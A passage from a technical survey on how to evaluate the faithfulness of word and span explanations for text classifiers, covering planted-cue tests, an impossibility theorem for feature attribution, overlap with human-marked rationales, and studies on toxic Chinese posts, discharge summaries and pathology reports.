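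Some of the low scores come from the test itself. Yes-or-no criteria often give both explanations the same rating, and a tie counts as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced yes-or-no answers with graded scores, one criterion's success rate on fact-checking rose from 0.8% to 82.4%. The edits also seem to have worked poorly on the analogy task, where the edited models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation less than half the time.

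These results concern written explanations, so they don't show how well comprehensiveness and sufficiency work for highlights. A planted cue could test this. If a classifier follows the cue "#0" in "a dull plot #0 , superb acting", a good criterion should score a highlight on "#0" above one on "superb", which is plausible but irrelevant to the prediction. A criterion that passes this test might still not suit a particular use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that a measurement can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

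### From planted cues to natural ones

Natural cues are less consistent than planted ones. Ebert and colleagues also tested their method, which groups texts by their high-scoring words, on a planted two-token rule. One group contained all 227 texts with the cue and no others. Their group of film reviews with numerical ratings contained only half of the 245 such reviews in the sample. Most of the other half had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens. The gradient may have given the ratings in these reviews low scores although BERT used them, or BERT may have relied on other words. The experiment can't show which, because nobody planted the ratings.

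The planted tokens were also new to the vocabulary, so the classifier learned them only as cues. This may make them easier to detect than ordinary words with many uses. Bastings and colleagues trained each classifier only once and studied only English texts with two labels. Their results justify trying the gradient norm first when looking for simple word cues in BERT, but not assuming that it works for other networks or more complex reasoning.

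Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an explanation method before using it in an audit. The developer trains a classifier that must use a known cue and checks whether the method finds it. The test is most informative if this classifier has the same network design as the real one and the cue resembles the one the developer suspects the real classifier uses. If the method misses the cue, the developer shouldn't rely on it to rule out similar shortcuts. Even if it finds the cue, it may miss others.

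### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some explanation methods can't guarantee better answers than guessing about how a model responds to changes in a feature. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** as described earlier, the scores add up to the change in output from the neutral input (or from the average output over several neutral inputs).
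- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with a neutral input outside the range of interest. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

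Suppose two models each have a single feature x, with a real input of 2 and a neutral input of 0. The first model's output is x/2. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2. Both outputs go from 0 at the neutral input to 1 at the real input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. A user can't tell the models apart from this score, even though a small increase in x above 2 raises the first output and lowers the second.

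The theorem generalizes this to any two behaviours that a user wants to distinguish. For any decision rule based only on the scores, in the worst case

(chance of recognizing the first behaviour) + (chance of recognizing the second) ≤ 1

Guessing by coin flip gives the same total. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, such as the coordinates of a word's vector or all the words in a span.

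The theorem concerns guarantees over all possible models, so it doesn't contradict the 0.99 precision of integrated gradients on single tokens in film reviews. A particular way of training may produce networks on which the method works, but the scores alone can't show that it has. The theorem also doesn't cover every question about text. If the mask token is the neutral input, replacing a word with it moves the word's vector outside the range the theorem describes.

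Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but didn't test text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better on images.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Gradient times input isn't complete in general either. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, but this guarantee doesn't extend to replacing one word with another, which is a large change.

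The theorem also doesn't cover attention weights, because they add up to one rather than to a change in the output. But they fail in a similar way. Reversing the toy classifier's final vector θ leaves them unchanged, so no rule based on them alone could tell the original classifier from the reversed one.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that, for ten features of a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Many questions about text need far fewer runs. A developer can find out whether the label would change without "superb acting" by deleting the phrase and running the classifier once.

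## Comparing extracted spans with the spans people mark

Many papers on span explanations compare the highlighted phrase with one that a person marked, instead of running the classifier again on altered text. This is simpler and avoids unnatural text, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Measuring overlap

Suppose a person marks "superb acting" as the reason for calling the toy text positive. Precision is the share of highlighted tokens that the person marked, and recall is the share of marked tokens that the method highlighted. Token F1 combines the two:

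token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Intersection over union (IoU) compares the same tokens in another way:

IoU = (tokens in both the highlight and the marked span) / (tokens in either)

A partial-match measure counts whole spans instead of tokens. A highlighted span matches a marked one if they overlap enough, for example by more than half.

| Highlight | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IoU | Covers more than half of the marked span |
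|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ", superb" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | no |
| "superb" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | no |
| ", superb acting" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | yes |
| The whole text | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | yes |

On a single text, IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two measures rank highlights in the same order, but partial match can rank them differently. If partial match measures only how much of the marked span is covered, highlighting the whole text counts as a match, so a careful version also penalizes extra words. Token F1 does not depend on whether the highlighted words are adjacent, although readers of FRESH's rationales found single spans easier to read than scattered words.

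All these measures need a cutoff between highlighted and unhighlighted words. Average precision uses the ranking instead, averaging the precision at each rank where a marked word appears. Signed contributions rank "superb" and "acting" first, for an average precision of 1. Attention ranks the comma first and scores 0.45 or 0.50, depending on how the program breaks the tie between "plot" and "acting".

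### What people mark

The collections differ in size and in what the annotators had to find:

| Texts | Number with marks | What people marked |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1,800 | Phrases that would tell someone to see or avoid the film |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 302 | Evidence for each diagnosis or procedure code |
| Cancer pathology reports | 89,718 | Text that supports the primary site of the cancer |
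| Chinese toxic posts | 2,533 | Toxic expressions |
| Sentence pairs from SNLI and FEVER | 7,071 | Spans in one text that relate to spans in the other |

The marked spans are an incomplete list of the evidence. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) use MDACE, a collection of discharge summaries. They note that if a summary mentions hypertension several times, the annotators may have marked only the first mention. A method that correctly highlights the second mention then loses points.

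The pathology reports come from *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Specialists reviewed about a tenth of the reports that software had coded automatically. They highlighted evidence when they disagreed with the software's first choice, so the reports with highlights may be harder than average.

Annotators can also mark words that a developer would not want a classifier to rely on. In the Chinese collection, CNTP, one marked span contains only the phrase for "people from Henan", a Chinese province. A classifier that treats every mention of a group as toxic would do well on such spans.

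### Toxic spans in Chinese posts

Li and colleagues tested ToxiTrace and several other methods on CNTP. They counted a span as correct if its overlap with the marked span exceeded 50%. Every row of this table except the last uses a RoBERTa classifier trained only on labels for whole posts. Gradient saliency here is the norm of the products of a token's vector and its gradient.

| Word score | Rule for choosing spans | Recall | Precision | F1 | Time |
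|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Top 15% of tokens | 39.0 | 36.2 | 37.5 | 42 seconds |
| Gradient saliency | Top 15% of tokens | 42.4 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 2 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | Top 15% of tokens | 58.3 | 60.0 | 59.1 | About 1.2 hours |
| Gradient saliency | Cliff scan | 71.3 | 59.9 | 65.1 | 2 minutes |
| Gradient saliency after training on spans | Cliff scan | 86.4 | 71.0 | 77.9 | 2 minutes |

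The fairest comparison is between attention at 37.5 and gradients at 52.3, because both used the top 15% of tokens. The larger gap, between 37.5 and 65.1, reflects both the choice of score and the cliff scan, which looks for steep rises and falls. Li and colleagues never applied the scan to attention or integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did better than gradient saliency under the same rule, so it might also have done better with the scan.

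With the scan, recall rose by 29 points and precision fell by 9. Part of the gain could therefore come from highlighting more text, and comparing the scan with the top 20% or 30% of tokens would help separate that effect from the effect of the scan itself.

Li and colleagues also report character-level overlap, where gradient saliency with the top 15% gets an F1 of 43.0 and attention gets 33.2. This comparison is less reliable because the saliency figures don't fit the relation between F1 and IoU given above. An F1 of 43.0 implies an IoU of 27.4, but the paper reports 33.6. The attention figures do fit, so the paper probably averages the two methods' scores over posts in different ways.

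### Training the gradients on marked spans

The last row of the table comes from a classifier trained to have large gradients on toxic words. No human marks went into this training. Li and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, each toxic post along with the spans that the cliff scan had found, and the model returned corrected spans. The training then added these terms:

- a penalty whenever the gradient norm of a toxic token is not at least 1 higher than that of a non-toxic token in the same post;
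- a penalty on non-toxic tokens with norms above the post's 15th percentile, and on toxic tokens with norms below a target slightly higher than the post's current maximum;
- a contrastive loss, which trains the classifier to match each post with written reasons for and against calling it toxic.

The gradient penalties account for most of the improvement. Without them, F1 was 65.2, almost the same as before the training. Removing the contrastive loss lowered F1 only to 75.2. When the classifier used its own cliff-scan spans without Gemini's corrections, F1 reached 72.0. Accuracy on COLD, a collection of offensive and inoffensive Chinese posts, rose from 82.7% to 83.8%.

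The small classifier came close to its teacher model, Gemini, which scored 80.4 on the marked spans. It also matched Qwen3-8B, a language model that scored 77.9 and took about seven times as long.

Training gradients to match a list of words doesn't guarantee that the classifier relies on those words, so Li and colleagues added a masking check on COLD. Masking the extracted spans lowered the predicted probability of toxicity more for the trained classifier than for the ordinary one. Masking the same number of random tokens raised the trained classifier's average confidence from 0.887 to 0.902.

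The random control is good evidence that the spans matter to the trained classifier. The comparison between the two classifiers is weaker evidence, because removal scores depend on how many words a classifier needs, and the trained one may also have had more text masked. COLD has no human-marked spans, so the check can't show whether the posts with the best overlap also have the most faithful highlights.

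English hate speech is also difficult. The earlier F1 scores were about 53% for tagging abuse in posts like those shown to Snapchat's moderators and 47% for Mihaila's network, but the posts and annotations differ too much for a direct comparison with CNTP.

### Attention times gradient times input

Medical coders have much longer texts to search. Edin and colleagues trained a classifier on discharge summaries of up to 6,000 tokens. Attention and gradient times input often gave bad explanations, but seldom of the same text. They therefore multiplied the two scores and called the result AttInGrad:

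AttInGrad scoreᵢ = αᵢ × ‖xᵢ ⊙ gᵢ‖

Here αᵢ is the attention weight for the code, xᵢ is the word's input vector and gᵢ is its gradient. The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-wise multiplication, and the double bars mean the norm. In the toy example, with the evidence as input, "superb" scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19, "dull" 0.08, "acting" 0.01 and the comma 0. Like an attention weight, the score has no sign, and it is high only if the token scores highly under both methods.

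The table gives averages over ten training runs. A marked span counts as found if the method highlights at least one of its tokens, and an explanation is empty if no token's score exceeds the cutoff. Edin and colleagues chose each cutoff using a separate set of marked summaries, so even these methods need some human annotation.

| Score | Token F1 (%) | Marked spans found (%) | Empty (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
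|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4 | 1.1 | 64.7 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Rollout | 3.1 | 25.1 | 0.0 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Gradient times input (norm) | 31.6 | 46.4 | 9.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 49.4 | 5.2 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Attention × its own gradient | 34.8 | 51.8 | 16.0 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Attention | 36.6 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 59.3 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

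AttInGrad has the best overlap and the best comprehensiveness, while gradient times input has the best sufficiency. The faithfulness scores here come from masking up to 100 tokens and dividing each drop in probability by the original probability, so they can't be compared with ERASER's.

Much of attention's poor performance comes from punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. They make up 32.2% of all tokens in the test summaries but only 5.8% of those in marked spans. Overlap and comprehensiveness were both lower in training runs where attention's top five tokens included more of them. Setting these tokens' scores to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2 and AttInGrad's from 41.5 to 42.4, which narrowed the gap between the two methods from 5.0 to 2.2 points.

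Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores information about the surrounding words in these tokens. Training does not determine where it does so, which would explain why F1 varied much more between runs for attention (standard deviation 5.3) than for gradient times input (1.2). A single training run could easily reverse the ranking of the two methods.

Attention does not always work this well on long texts. In *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023) tested Longformer, a transformer in which most tokens attend only to nearby ones, on film reviews with human-marked rationales. The classifier's F1 for the labels was about 94%, but the last layer's attention had a token F1 of only 5.9% on positive reviews and 5.7% on negative ones. Random scores had a token F1 of 5.5% and 6.0%, respectively.

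Bujel and colleagues got much better results with a different design. They ran RoBERTa on each sentence separately and trained one attention layer over all the resulting token vectors, with a penalty that pushed most of the scores towards zero. Token F1 rose to 25.5% and 27.3%, but F1 for the labels fell by 3 to 4 points. They aimed only for plausible rationales, and their results don't show whether Longformer used other words or used the marked ones without attending to them in its last layer.

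### Single words, word pairs and span pairs

Sun and colleagues tested whether spans make better explanations than words for tasks that compare two texts. They scored single tokens, token pairs, and span pairs formed by clustering the token pairs. They built versions of each kind of explanation based on attention, integrated gradients and Shapley values. They tested BERT and BART, an encoder-decoder transformer, on SNLI and FEVER.

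They measured four properties, keeping the number of highlighted tokens equal across the three kinds of explanation:

- **Faithfulness:** how often the label changes after removing the highlighted words or keeping only those words.
- **Agreement with people:** average precision against human marks, both for the words and for the links between them.
- **Simulatability:** how much the highlights help a second model predict the first model's labels.
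- **Complexity:** the entropy of the scores, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is each score's share of the total. Lower entropy means that a few scores stand out.

In the toy text, the attention weights have an entropy of 1.64, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six equal scores. The sizes of the contributions have an entropy of 0.87. Low entropy doesn't make an explanation correct, since putting all the weight on the comma would give an entropy of zero.

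These are the results for BERT on SNLI. The simulatability column gives the gain in F1 points over a second model given no highlights.

| Explanation | Source | Agreement on words | Agreement on links | Simulatability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Attention | 77.6 | – | 1.0 | 1.64 |
| Tokens | Integrated gradients | 70.7 | – | 1.3 | 1.91 |
| Tokens | Shapley values | 75.5 | – | 2.7 | 2.08 |
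| Token pairs | Attention | 79.6 | 37.0 | 0.6 | 1.43 |
| Token pairs | Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 35.1 | 1.1 | 2.30 |
| Token pairs | Shapley values | 74.9 | 29.0 | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| Span pairs | Attention | 78.3 | 57.4 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| Span pairs | Integrated gradients | 76.5 | 39.4 | 4.2 | 2.10 |
| Span pairs | Shapley values | 75.6 | 30.2 | 3.2 | 2.05 |

Word agreement is high even for random tokens (76.3) and random span pairs (77.0), probably because the marked spans cover most of the words in such short texts. Across both models and datasets, span pairs beat their random baseline in seven of twelve cases, and single tokens in only two.

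Agreement on links is more informative. Span pairs agreed with people's links better than token pairs did in all twelve cases, and better than random span pairs did in eleven. For span pairs, attention agreed with people's links better than integrated gradients did for both models on both datasets, by margins of less than 1 point to 18 points. Integrated gradients agreed better on the words in three of the four cases. Attention may therefore show which phrases belong together better than integrated gradients does, even where it is worse at identifying which words matter.

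Span pairs also helped the second model most in the majority of cases, with gains of 1.8 to 7.9 points. With attention or integrated gradients as the source, they always beat single tokens. But the gains depended on the format. When Sun and colleagues added the highlighted words to the end of the text instead of marking them in place, single tokens from integrated gradients did slightly better than span pairs for BERT on SNLI, with a gain of 3.7 points against 3.5. The second model also received highlights at test time, and their positions could reveal the label, as an extractor's choice of punctuation could in FRESH. The gain doesn't necessarily mean that a person would understand the classifier better.

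Span pairs did worst on comprehensiveness. Single tokens scored best in seven of twelve cases and token pairs in the other five. For sufficiency, Sun and colleagues report that span pairs scored best in seven of twelve cases and single tokens in three. This result is uncertain because the paper's formula gives higher scores to explanations that preserve the label, but according to its charts, lower scores are better.

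### When overlap and faithfulness come apart

Sun and colleagues see a trade-off in these results, since the explanations that agreed best with people had the lowest comprehensiveness. Basu and Chakraborty also found almost no correlation between faithfulness and agreement with human rationales. Edin and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they trained another version of their classifier to make its attention weights match the marked spans. Its accuracy in assigning codes hardly changed. Each cell gives token F1 and then sufficiency, where lower is better:

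| Score | Ordinary training | Training on marked spans |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6, 0.29 | 42.2, 0.42 |
| Gradient times input (norm) | 31.6, 0.17 | 32.0, 0.26 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5, 0.22 | 43.0, 0.34 |

Attention overlapped more with the marked spans after this training, but its sufficiency got worse. If the classifier had learned to rely on the marked words, the gradient scores should have shifted towards those words too, but they barely did. Edin and colleagues therefore think that the training mainly corrected which words received high attention, without changing which words the classifier used.

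Sufficiency rose, and so worsened, for all three scores, not only attention, so the classifier itself may have come to depend on more of the text. The results for attention also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Attention's comprehensiveness hardly changed, going from 0.82 to 0.84. The experiment shows that overlap can improve without a matching gain in faithfulness, but it is weaker evidence that training on spans makes attention less faithful.

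Edin and colleagues also got similar overlap without training on marked spans. They trained a classifier to give the same predictions when about 90% of the input was masked. AttInGrad on this classifier had an F1 of 41.9 and a sufficiency of 0.18.

Metzner and colleagues show why a faithful highlight might miss the marked words altogether. They trained two transformer designs to identify the primary site of a cancer, using the full reports, only the marked spans, or the reports without them. These are the accuracies on full test reports:

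| Training text | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| Reports without the marked spans | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| Marked spans only | 0.801 | 0.780 |

The marked spans average 13.6 words, about 4% of a report, and the rest of the text contains nearly all the information needed for the label. Some of that text may repeat the diagnosis. A classifier trained on full reports could therefore choose the right label from words the specialists didn't mark, although the experiment doesn't show which words it uses. Classifying rare cancers depended slightly more on the marked spans. Without those spans, the average F1 over all 69 sites fell by 0.014 for the first design and 0.018 for the second.

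Metzner and colleagues also compared attention with the marks on 2,446 test reports. The classifier trained without the marked spans gave them about as much attention as the one trained on full reports. High overlap between attention and the marks on a test report therefore doesn't show that the classifier learned its task from the passages people consider decisive.

Overlap is least meaningful when the classifier is wrong. Edin and colleagues found much better overlap for codes that the classifier predicted correctly than for those it missed. They argue that when a classifier makes a mistake or relies on irrelevant words, an explanation can look plausible only if it does not reflect the classifier's actual reasoning. A developer who chooses explanation methods by overlap alone would favour those that hide such failures.

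### What overlap is good for

Overlap is the right measure when the task is to find a passage, as when a medical coder checks a suggested code. Finding more of the marked spans then matters more than matching their exact boundaries, and explanations should rarely be empty. AttInGrad helps the coder in practice because it finds more of the marked spans than attention does and gives fewer empty explanations.

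Overlap can also help a developer choose a rule for turning scores into spans. Li and colleagues kept the classifier and saliency scores the same when they switched from selecting the top 15% of tokens to using the cliff scan, so the change in overlap came from the rule. As with removal tests, random spans of the same length provide the baseline.

An auditor can learn more by measuring both how far a highlight overlaps with the words people marked and how much the classifier's prediction changes when the highlighted words are removed. If people marked the same words but removing them has little effect, the highlight may give users unjustified confidence. If removing the highlighted words has a large effect but people marked other words, the classifier may be using a shortcut. The auditor should then read some of these texts, because the highlighted words may be valid evidence that the annotators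 left unmarked.
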